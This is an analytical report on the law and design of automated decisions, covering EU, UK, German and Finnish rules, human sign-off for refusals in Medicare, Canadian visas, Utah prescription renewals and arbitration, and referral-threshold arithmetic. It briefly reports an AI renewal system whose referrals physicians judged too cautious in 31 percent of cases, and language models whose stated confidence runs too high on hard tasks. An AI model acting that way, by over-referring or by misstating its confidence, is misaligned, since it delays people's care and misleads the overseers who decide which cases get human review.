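For every other significant automated decision, the deployer must inform the person, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22(3) contains similar safeguards, but the EU also limits which decisions a machine may take. In Britain, the safeguards largely replace that limit. The difference matters most to people who never object. Under the EU rule, a bank may have to keep a loan officer on a case even if the applicant would not contest a refusal, whereas under the British rule the same applicant gets human intervention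 only by asking for it.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and requires the deployer to consider how far profiling produced the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI that people who check a system's recommendations should play an active part, weigh each recommendation against the other available information, and have the authority and competence to depart from it. A token approval therefore does not take a decision outside the rules. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement without a new Act, so a deployer has to watch for changes.

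The 2025 Act is data protection law and does not transfer any official's power to a computer. A British bank can rely on it directly, but a British agency still needs a basis in public law, such as the one the 1998 Act provides for benefits decisions. Without one, an agency could comply with all the new data protection rules and still issue decisions that a court would set aside.

### Germany excludes discretion

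Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The authority therefore needs a rule besides Section 35a, such as the one in road traffic law that allows automated decisions on registering vehicles online.

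The two excluded kinds of latitude arise at different points in a legal rule. An authority has discretion when the conditions of the rule hold and it may still choose what to do. If a statute says an office "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship, the office can find hardship and still have to decide whether to waive all, part or none of the fee. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it the final decision on whether a condition holds, and a court checks that decision only for certain kinds of error. Examiners marking an oral exam have such a margin.

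Vague words do not always create such a margin. German courts usually decide for themselves what a term like "reliable" or "hardship" requires, and treat the question as having one correct answer. The wording of Section 35a therefore does not rule out full automation of decisions that depend on these terms, even though applying them takes judgement and a programmer would find them difficult to turn into rules.

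Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess tax entirely by automatic means, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's declaration. As in the benefits code, this is allowed only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The Fiscal Code gives this permission directly, so no second law is necessary. It also provides a field on the return for facts that taxpayers think call for individual attention, and completing it gives a reason for an official to handle the case. For example, a taxpayer who doubts that the form can capture an unusual home-office arrangement can explain it there before the assessment, instead of objecting afterwards. The code also requires the authorities to check a random selection of the returns that nobody flags in this way.

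### Finland makes officials write the rules first

Finland responded to the ombudsman's criticism with general legislation, which took effect in May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration. If something does, an official can assess that part and the system can complete the rest. In a housing claim, for example, an official could decide whether two people share a household, and the software could then calculate the benefit.

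The automatic part must follow decision rules that people have written in advance, based on the applicable law. A model that learns its own criteria from past claims does not meet this requirement, because no official wrote the criteria. Kela's change-over procedure uses the kind of rule that does meet it. An official can read the condition about the payment period and say whether it matches the legislation.

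A companion law on information management requires the authority to adopt a formal decision before it puts the system into use, and to specify who is responsible for it. Kela and Varma have both issued such decisions. The requirement addresses a problem the ombudsman had raised. The Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, but when software handles a claim from start to finish, no official has done anything in that case. The 2023 rules make the people who approved and supervise the procedure responsible.

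The person affected must also have a free way to object, and a human must review the objection, so an authority cannot use a second automated system to reject complaints about the first. Finland thus requires people to write the rules and review objections, but it allows a system to make the decision itself without human involvement.

### Whether ability can supply authority

The bar on machine discretion belongs to public law. Neither the GDPR nor the British Act of 2025 contains such a bar, and a private bank's choice of borrowers is discretionary almost by nature. Public law differs because a legislature often leaves a choice to officials when it cannot foresee every case, and it expects someone to look at each case that comes up.

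English law has a separate rule against fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry with power to pay investment grants refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a policy, provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Conventional software with a £25 cut-off would have refused every application for a cheaper item, whatever the applicant wrote in the accompanying letter.

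Language models weaken this objection considerably. A model can read the letter, detect that the total is far out of proportion to the price of one cylinder, compare the case with the purpose of the scheme and write reasons addressed to the company. It can do this for every applicant, while an official with two hundred files may in practice apply a rigid rule of thumb. If discretion is meant to ensure that someone considers individual circumstances, a ban that was sensible for software with fixed cut-offs may now deny people the attention it was supposed to secure.

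Ability and authority are separate questions in law. The suspensions in *Barnard* were void even though the port manager may have been a better judge of dockworkers than the board. A more capable model gives a legislature a reason to change section 35a, but German authorities are bound by the section until it is changed. This is correct as current law, but it does not explain why a legislature should keep the bar.

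Responsibility is a better reason for keeping it. When the law allows several outcomes, somebody has to answer for the choice between them. Finland's solution works because officials can read and approve each rule. Nobody can approve a language model's weighing of circumstances in that way before the cases arrive. A legislature that wanted to let a model weigh them would need a new way to assign responsibility for lawful but harsh refusals, and a way to detect when the model starts favouring one kind of claimant over another.

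The bar on automating discretionary decisions also gives an agency that wants to automate a reason to reduce discretion. It can ask for legislation that replaces the discretion with a fixed rule, or tighten its internal guidelines until hardly any choice remains. Either way, the machine decides only what the law permits, but no one can take a claimant's unusual circumstances into account any longer. The agency may lawfully keep the discretion and have a model prepare the file, provided that an official makes the choice. If the official merely signs off on the model's output, the agency has moved the discretion to the model without authority.

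### What a deployer must be able to answer

Before a system starts to decide cases alone, the deployer should be able to answer yes to each of these questions that applies to it:

- If we are a public body, does a specific legal provision let a machine take this kind of decision, beyond a general power to use computers?
- Does that provision cover every outcome the system can produce, including refusals and demands for repayment?
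- Have we checked the governing law for words such as "may" or "reasonable", and sent to an official every choice that the law does not let a machine make?
- Is the rule that the system applies itself lawful?
- Where the law requires people to write the decision rules, can we show who wrote and approved them?
- If we are subject to the GDPR, does one of the three exceptions apply under the text in force today, and can we prove necessity if we rely on a contract?
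- Do we have a separate legal ground for any sensitive data that influences the outcome?
- Can a person who objects reach someone with the power to change the result, from the day the first decision goes out?
- Is there a named person who is responsible for the system and has the authority to switch it off?

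## Choosing which outcomes the machine may make final

A deployer that may lawfully automate a decision does not have to automate every outcome. Under the most common rule, the machine may approve a request, but only a person may refuse one. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) describes a model for ranking households for humanitarian aid. The software can build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Versions of the rule apply to Canadian visitor visas, much American health coverage and a trial of AI prescription renewals in Utah. By contrast, a person signs every result from the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

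### Why refusals go to people

Suppose a benefits system makes two mistakes. It awards 200 euros a month to a household that does not qualify, and it refuses 200 euros a month to one that does. The agency barely notices its loss, and it can look for overpayments whenever it chooses. The refused household may fall behind on its rent, and it has to start any appeal itself, which many people with a good case never do. If an official must approve every refusal, human review covers the errors that the people harmed are least able to correct.

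The rule also requires little manual work when most applicants qualify, because software settles most cases and officials have more time for the rest.

Supporters sometimes give a different reason for the rule. Senator Becker, who wrote California's law on AI in health insurance, argued in a statement published by the California State Senate that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's medical history and needs. This may be true, but it counts equally against automatic approvals, since a program that lacks the history can also approve the wrong treatment. The better argument is about who bears the harm, and it holds even if the machine's approvals and denials are equally accurate.

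### Where the rule falls short

A wrong grant often harms people outside the organisation that makes it, contrary to the rule's assumption. An agency may later reclaim a benefit from someone who has already spent it. An unsuitable drug can injure the patient who asked for it, and a driver licensed in error can injure a stranger.

Delay is a second weakness. A system that is not allowed to refuse requests can still leave them open, and for someone in pain a long enough wait has the same effect as a refusal. The wait may be worse, because there is no decision to appeal. Nowak's aid model, for example, plans within a fixed budget and never rejects anyone, but a household far enough down the queue will get nothing once the money runs out.

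The rule also exposes some people to closer scrutiny than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for visas, and 900 in each group are eligible. The software clears 800 people from the first group and 500 from the second, and refers the rest to officers. If nine in ten of the referred people in each group are eligible, officers see 180 eligible people from the first group and 450 from the second. If they wrongly refuse one in ten of them, they refuse 18 eligible people from the first group and 45 from the second. Members of the second group are then two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the software refused nobody and the officers treated both groups alike. Officers may also read a referral as a warning, which would widen the gap. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a risk model helped to choose whose claims officials examined.

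### Health cover in the United States

Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. California's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. Software may still approve requests. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with a similar aim in 2025.

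California's law also forbids software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, and a health plan must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs. Software can still reject a request without a clinician if the reason is unrelated to medical need, such as lapsed coverage.

State insurance laws of this kind do not govern traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are over 65 or have disabilities. In January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced prior authorisation in six states for more than a dozen Medicare services, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests, and each request receives a provisional affirmation or a non-affirmation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),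 the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The requirement does not cover approvals.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. The clinician rule did not prevent this plan because it does not apply to approvals.

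The early figures on refusals are mixed. In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and the share rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, so they were not simply signing refusals. But about one Texas patient in five had to wait for a second review before getting approval. Elsewhere, EFF's records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the contractor for Washington State, denied more than it approved. We cannot tell from these counts how many denials were wrong, because CMS chose services it considered prone to waste or fraud.

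The evidence of delay is clearer. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that in early February the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. In an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two.

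CMS makes the problem worse by paying the contractors a share of the spending they avert. A contractor earns nothing from a denial if the provider resubmits the request and gets it approved within 120 days, as the National Law Review explains, and has to give the money back if the provider performs the service anyway and wins an appeal. But if the doctor and patient give up, the contractor keeps its share. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim, so the provider has to risk going unpaid. CMS also lowers the pay of contractors with poor quality scores, but by only 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF.

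In the pilot's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, takes these figures from a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, so WISeR probably caused the drop. The data also cover patients without Medicare, so the drop among patients subject to the pilot could be larger. The study cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges.

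A drop like this can come from denials, patients who gave up waiting, and doctors who stopped asking. Only denials give a clinician a refusal to review, so the clinician rule does not help a patient whose doctor has stopped suggesting the injection.

WISeR's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and the temporary spending law that left it running expires on 11 December 2026.

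### Visitor visas in Canada

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), automates a favourable finding rather than a whole decision. In 2018 it began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended the system to all such applications from outside Canada. Some sorting rules come from experienced officers, and others from machine learning on past decisions.

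For the most routine applications, the software finds the applicant eligible, which broadly means that the applicant is a genuine visitor who will leave at the end of the stay. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record or a security concern, bars the person from Canada, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer assesses eligibility too. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer therefore makes the final decision on every visa, although in a routine case nobody may have considered whether the applicant is likely to leave.

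IRCC has reported that routine applications pass the eligibility stage up to 87 percent faster. This benefits those applicants, and the time saved could also help people with complicated files. But faster processing is not evidence that the software picks the right people for the faster route.

The concern about unequal scrutiny applies here. A model trained on past decisions will tend to treat applicants as routine if they resemble people officers approved in the past. Someone with an unusual work history, or from a place with few earlier approvals, is more likely to face an officer who can refuse them. The officer would make the decision to refuse, but the software would have helped determine who risked refusal. A refused applicant can apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision, but cannot appeal on the merits. If a visitor receives a visa in error, a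 border officer can still turn them away.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Wrongly granting a prescription renewal can harm the patient. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions under an agreement in which the state waives rules that would otherwise prevent this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

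The system may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against a prescription database and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers meet its guidelines, it approves the renewal.

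The case goes to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, a complication exceeds the system's safety thresholds, or the patient asks for one at any point. A pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can also refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
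- For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, only 10 percent of cases will be checked in the second stage. Each prescription must still carry someone's name. The agreement protects a "named prescriber" from professional discipline for relying on the AI if being named is their only role and they do not deal with the patient. After the first stage, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who had not reviewed the case before the patient took the drug.

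In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. They wanted more information on the rest, which then went to a second physician. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a physician without recommending renewal, and physicians considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 recommendations that the first physician would not yet have accepted, about 22 that neither physician accepted, and about 87 unnecessary referrals.

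The 97 percent figure is generous because it counts a renewal as sound if either of two physicians accepted it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has commissioned an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a relevant symptom, the reviewer might not have noticed the omission. More importantly, the pilot was still in its first stage in August, so these figures come from a system with mandatory sign-off and cannot show what happens when a renewal takes effect without it.

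The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That review answers the objection for the current stage of the pilot, but not for the later ones. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

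About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. The lack of reports is weak evidence about wrong renewals, because a patient who receives the expected drug has no obvious reason to complain.

Utah has since applied the same staged design to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health that covers creams and other topical treatments for acne, but not severe acne or oral drugs. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system issues them, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments that people have already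 approved. A mistake would likely do less harm than one involving many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners and treatments for heart failure.

### An arbitrator's draft award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who agree to a decision based only on documents, without a hearing. It developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, using more than 1,500 past construction arbitration decisions and feedback from human arbitrators.

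The AAA's system organises the claims and evidence, and the parties can check whether its summary represents their positions correctly. It then drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and signs. No award therefore becomes final without a person's approval, whether or not the case is unusual. The AAA promotes the service as faster and cheaper, but speed and cost don't show how often the arbitrator departs from the draft.

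In a dispute between two parties, a rule that lets the machine grant claims but not refuse them would make no sense, because neither outcome is safe to automate. If a builder claims 80,000 dollars from a property owner, granting the claim takes the money from the owner, and refusing it leaves the builder unpaid.

The award is also hard to undo. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set one aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and not for an ordinary mistake about the facts. Review after the award takes effect would come too late for most errors, so the person has to approve it beforehand. It is a separate question whether someone who starts from a finished draft still exercises independent judgement.

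### Comparing the four

**Reversibility** varies even between outcomes that look alike. An arbitral award is close to permanent, whereas a traveller refused in error can apply again, though perhaps too late to attend a funeral. A Medicare provider can resubmit a request, but that does not undo the weeks the patient spent in pain. Utah's 90-day limit gives the system another chance to detect an unsuitable drug, but it cannot undo an injury that has already happened.

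The harm each kind of error would do determines whether the direction of an outcome is a useful guide. With visas, a wrong refusal usually hurts the applicant more than a wrong eligibility finding hurts Canada, so the usual rule is reasonable. Under WISeR the balance is less certain, because a wrong approval costs public money and may expose the patient to a useless procedure. In Utah either error affects the patient, who takes an unsuitable drug or runs out of one they need. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. Even if these figures are too high, missing a renewal can clearly harm a patient.

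The arrangements also differ in whether people **consent** to them. Utah patients and both parties to an AI-assisted arbitration agree to take part, while visa applicants and Medicare patients have the system imposed on them. Consent means more when two companies with lawyers are settling a construction dispute than when a patient is refilling a prescription, because the patient can judge how convenient the service is but not how likely it is to miss a drug interaction. Refills therefore still need a check, even when the patient has agreed to use the system.

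It also matters **whether the person affected can tell** that something went wrong. The losing party in an arbitration can examine a reasoned award. A refused traveller knows the outcome, but not always the real reason. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed received what they asked for, and may blame a new symptom on age. When the people affected cannot notice an error, complaints will not reveal it, and the deployer has to audit a sample of decisions to find it.

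### Sorting the outcomes

Direction is therefore only one of several factors. In the table, "referred" means the machine may settle some cases of this kind but must send the rest to a person, and "human-only" means it may not settle any of them.

| Outcome | Category | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A grant whose errors mainly cost the deployer, such as a small benefit | Machine-final | The deployer audits a random sample and does not reclaim money that people spent in good faith |
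| A grant that could injure the recipient or somebody else, such as a drug renewal | Referred, except within narrow limits set in advance | People sign off all early cases, and the limits widen only when the results justify it |
| A refusal based on a plain fact that the person can check, such as lapsed insurance | Machine-final | The notice states the fact, and correcting it reopens the case without an appeal |
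| A refusal based on judgement, such as medical necessity or a visitor's intentions | Human-only | The person has the time and authority to grant the request |
| A request still open at its deadline | Referred | A named person decides at once, or the request counts as granted |
| An outcome that one party wins and another loses, with little chance of appeal | Human-only | The machine may prepare a draft if both parties agree |

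The row on plain facts is an exception to the usual rule because it lets a machine refuse. Kela, for example, automatically rejects bills for uncancelled appointments. Sending such a refusal to an official would add little if the rule requires no judgement and the applicant can easily show that the bill was for something else. If the refusal would immediately cut off someone's income or treatment, a person should still check it first, since even a simple fact can be recorded wrongly.

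Treating late requests as granted is the most contestable entry. Michigan has such a rule for health insurers' prior authorisations. The rule removes the advantage of leaving a request unanswered, but it will also grant some requests that should have been refused. A deployer close to the deadline may also refuse a request in a hurry to prevent automatic approval. The rule suits an injection for back pain better than a drug that could be dangerous. Late requests for such drugs should go to a physician.

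Outcomes may also need to move between categories when a system's scope grows. Pavelle hopes to extend Doctronic's list to injected drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned that suppliers may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received (reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Good results with blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence of how well the AI handles insulin, so physicians should approve the first insulin renewals in advance even if tablet renewals no longer need a sign-off.

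## Deciding which cases go to a person, and checking those that do not

A deployer that lets a machine settle only some claims of a given kind needs a rule for choosing which claims go to a person. If the system refers cases by their estimated chance of error, the deployer can work out the best referral threshold with simple arithmetic, provided the estimates are sound and the deployer knows how often its reviewers make mistakes. If the estimates are too low, the extra errors end up in cases that no person examines, so the deployer also needs a separate way to check those cases.

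### Abstaining and deferring

The basic technique is selective prediction, in which the system produces an outcome with a measure of its confidence and abstains when that confidence is too low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an outcome, and selective accuracy, the share of those outcomes that are right. A higher confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy. Researchers still use a rule for abstaining that Chow worked out in the 1950s and 1970s.

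Selective prediction refers cases to a person based only on how well the machine is likely to do, but a person may do no better on those cases. Learning to defer adds a model of the person, so that the system refers a case when the person is likely to do better than the machine. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the method to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 included human experts' decisions in the objective that a system learns to minimise.

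Suppose the machine has a 10 percent chance of error on each of two claims. One depends on a handwritten letter, which reviewers misread 4 percent of the time, and the other on a long calculation, which they get wrong 15 percent of the time. Selective prediction treats the claims alike because it considers only the machine's chance of error. A system that has learned to defer would send the claim with the letter to a reviewer and decide the one with the calculation itself. To learn this, it needs records of reviewers' decisions on claims whose correct outcome is known.

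The extra modelling does not always help. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared referral rules for a model that predicts when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. It assigned a penalty of 1 to an expert review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. Chow's simple confidence rule had a penalty of 0.416 a day, compared with 1.048 and 1.310 for two versions of learning to defer. Yu and colleagues had adapted these versions to leave the prediction model unchanged and trained them on simulated expert decisions, so the full methods might have done better.

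### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the machine's outcome is wrong, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's error rate. If nobody reviews the case, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person reviews it and decides afresh, the deployer pays *c* for the review and still faces an expected loss of *hL* from the reviewer's mistakes. A referral is therefore worthwhile when

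*pL* > *c* + *hL*

and dividing by *L* gives the rule:

**refer when *p* > *c*/*L* + *h***

Yu and colleagues derive a more general version of this rule that can weight wrong approvals and wrong refusals differently. The two versions are the same when the weights are equal.

Take an agency with 100,000 claims. A review costs 20 euros, an error costs 500 euros, and reviewers get 6 percent of claims wrong. The threshold is 20/500 + 6 percent, or 10 percent. Four points of this pay for the review, and the other six allow for the reviewer's own mistakes. The machine's claims fall into three groups:

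| Group | Claims | Chance of machine error | Machine errors | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | Machine-final |
| Middle | 12,000 | 6% | 720 | Machine-final |
| High risk | 8,000 | 25% | 2,000 | Referred |

Without referrals, the agency makes 3,520 errors. When it refers the high-risk group, reviewers get 6 percent of those 8,000 claims wrong, which is 480 errors instead of 2,000. The total falls to 2,000 errors, but 1,520 of them are in claims that no one reviews.

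| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Cost of errors and reviews (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 3,520 | 1,760,000 |
| Refer the high-risk group | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,160,000 |
| Refer the middle group too | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Refer everything | 100,000 | 6,000 | 5,000,000 |

Reviewing the middle group costs another 240,000 euros and only replaces 720 machine errors with 720 human ones. Reviewing everything makes the agency's decisions worse, because people who are wrong 6 percent of the time then decide 80,000 claims on which the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time. Real reviewers would probably do better than 6 percent on these easy claims, so the last row overstates the damage, but their error rate would have to fall below 1 percent to improve on the machine. Yu and colleagues prove that reviewing any group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewers are more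 accurate than the machine on that group.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers decide afresh, which has to be tested with experiments and field data. Suppose instead that they let 70 percent of the machine's errors stand and add none of their own. Then 1,400 of the 2,000 errors in the high-risk group remain, and the total is 2,920. The threshold for review also rises, because a review now removes only 30 percent of the expected loss. It is worthwhile only when 0.3*pL* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is above 13.3 percent.

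Less effective reviewers therefore justify fewer referrals, at least for a deployer that wants the lowest total cost. They can require more referrals if the deployer has committed to a fixed level of reliability, because the machine has to keep only its safest cases to make up for the reviewers' mistakes. When *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for businesses, lowered its assumed rate of successful human review from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases going to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3 percent. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

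Choosing *L* is partly a moral decision. If an agency counts only its own administrative loss, say 200 euros, the threshold is 16 percent. If it counts the harm to a household that loses its rent money, and sets *L* at 2,000 euros, the threshold falls to 7 percent. However large the loss, the threshold can't go below 6 percent, because below that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the machine. When errors cause very large losses, better reviewers may therefore help more than a lower threshold.

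The threshold for referring a case to a person can also differ between refusals and grants. In the salmon example, if the reviewer never errs, Yu and colleagues' rule refers a day that the model classifies as safe when the chance of error is above 1 percent, but refers a day classified as dangerous only when that chance is above 33 percent. The common practice of sending all refusals to people amounts to setting the threshold for refusals at zero.

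### When the estimates are wrong

The rule compares *p* with a number, so the value of *p* has to be accurate. A system is well calibrated if the chances of error it states match the actual error rates. For example, about 6 percent of the claims it gives a 6 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the machine estimates a 6 percent chance of error for the middle group, but the true rate is 15 percent. The rule then sends none of these 12,000 claims to reviewers, although their true error rate is well above the threshold. They contain 1,800 errors instead of 720, which brings the agency's total to 3,080. With accurate estimates, the agency would have referred the group and made 2,000 errors in total. The additional reviews would have cost 240,000 euros and prevented errors costing 540,000.

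A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator from six kinds of warning sign, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It was better than plain confidence at ranking wrong predictions above right ones, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it cost more to use, at 0.567 units a day against 0.416, and it sent 44 percent of days to review, compared with 31 percent for the simple confidence rule. The threshold for supposedly safe days was 1 percent, so the estimator had to distinguish very small risks after learning from only 1,195 examples.

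Several standard methods correct calibration by comparing the system's scores with known outcomes. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) lists Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores; isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape; and temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's confidence figures more or less extreme by the same factor. Each method needs claims with known correct outcomes, including claims that the machine would normally settle alone.

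For language models, it is also not obvious which number to use as *p*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. If a deployer uses stated confidence to decide which cases go to a person, testing the model's word probabilities therefore does not show whether that confidence is well calibrated.

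*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was too high on average, especially on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones. A system with this pattern underestimates its errors in the cases where people could help most and sends them easy cases instead. Greater accuracy does not reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better than older ones, although two models did better than the human tester. Further training by reinforcement learning can also make calibration worse, according to research cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements. A deployer should therefore repeat its calibration tests after every model update, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

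### Confident errors and neglected groups

Even a well-calibrated system makes some errors with high confidence. In the example, the low-risk group contains 800 errors among 80,000 claims. To find them through referral, the agency would have to review every claim in the group, and reviewers with a 6 percent error rate would make 4,800 mistakes.

These errors may be concentrated among particular people. Suppose 5,000 of the low-risk claims come from people with irregular earnings, and the machine gets 12 percent of them wrong. That makes 600 errors, while the other 75,000 claims contain only 200. The overall error rate is still 1 percent, so a calibration test on the whole group would not detect the problem. But the error rate for people with irregular earnings is above the 10 percent threshold, so their claims should go to a reviewer.

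Jones and colleagues found this problem when they tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which earlier research had found models relying on misleading cues. One model looks for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These may be the patients whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

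As the models abstained more often, average accuracy rose in all five collections. For the groups that the models served worst, the results were much less encouraging:

- In a collection of face photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. The more confident the model was about these people, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- In three collections, accuracy for that group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
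- In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77 to 95 percent.

Here a group suffers because the system refers its members too seldom, whereas the group in the previous section's visa example suffered because the software referred its members too often. A deployer cannot tell from referral figures alone which is happening, so it has to compare error rates by group.

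Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all the groups. This training requires data on who belongs to which group. An agency may not hold such data, and the law may restrict its use of information about health or ethnic origin, for example. The deployer also has to identify the right groups, and some, such as patients without a chest tube, are easy to overlook.

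### Changing caseloads and limited staff

A system calibrated on last year's claims can be wrong about this year's if the claims change. For example, unemployment may rise in an industry whose workers seldom claimed benefits before, or a new form may change how people describe their income.

Yu and colleagues tested a safeguard for unfamiliar cases. It measures how far a case lies from the training data and, beyond a set distance, treats the chance of error as at least 50 percent. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the safeguard flagged every case for expert review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only when the experts never erred and had unlimited time. In the claims example, it would mean 100,000 reviews and cost 2 million euros. Such a safeguard also cannot detect a change in the correct answer when the cases look the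 same. If parliament lowers an income limit, the next day's claims may look just like the previous day's, but the machine's old outcomes are now wrong for some of them.

Staffing often determines the threshold in practice. If the agency has enough reviewers for only 5,000 claims, it cannot refer all 8,000 in the high-risk group. The remaining 3,000 contain about 750 errors, and total errors rise from 2,000 to 2,570. Yu and colleagues show that an office with limited capacity should review cases in order of expected saving, from highest to lowest, and stop if the saving reaches zero. Each high-risk review in the example saves an average of 75 euros after the cost of the review, so hiring reviewers for the other 3,000 claims would save a net 225,000 euros.

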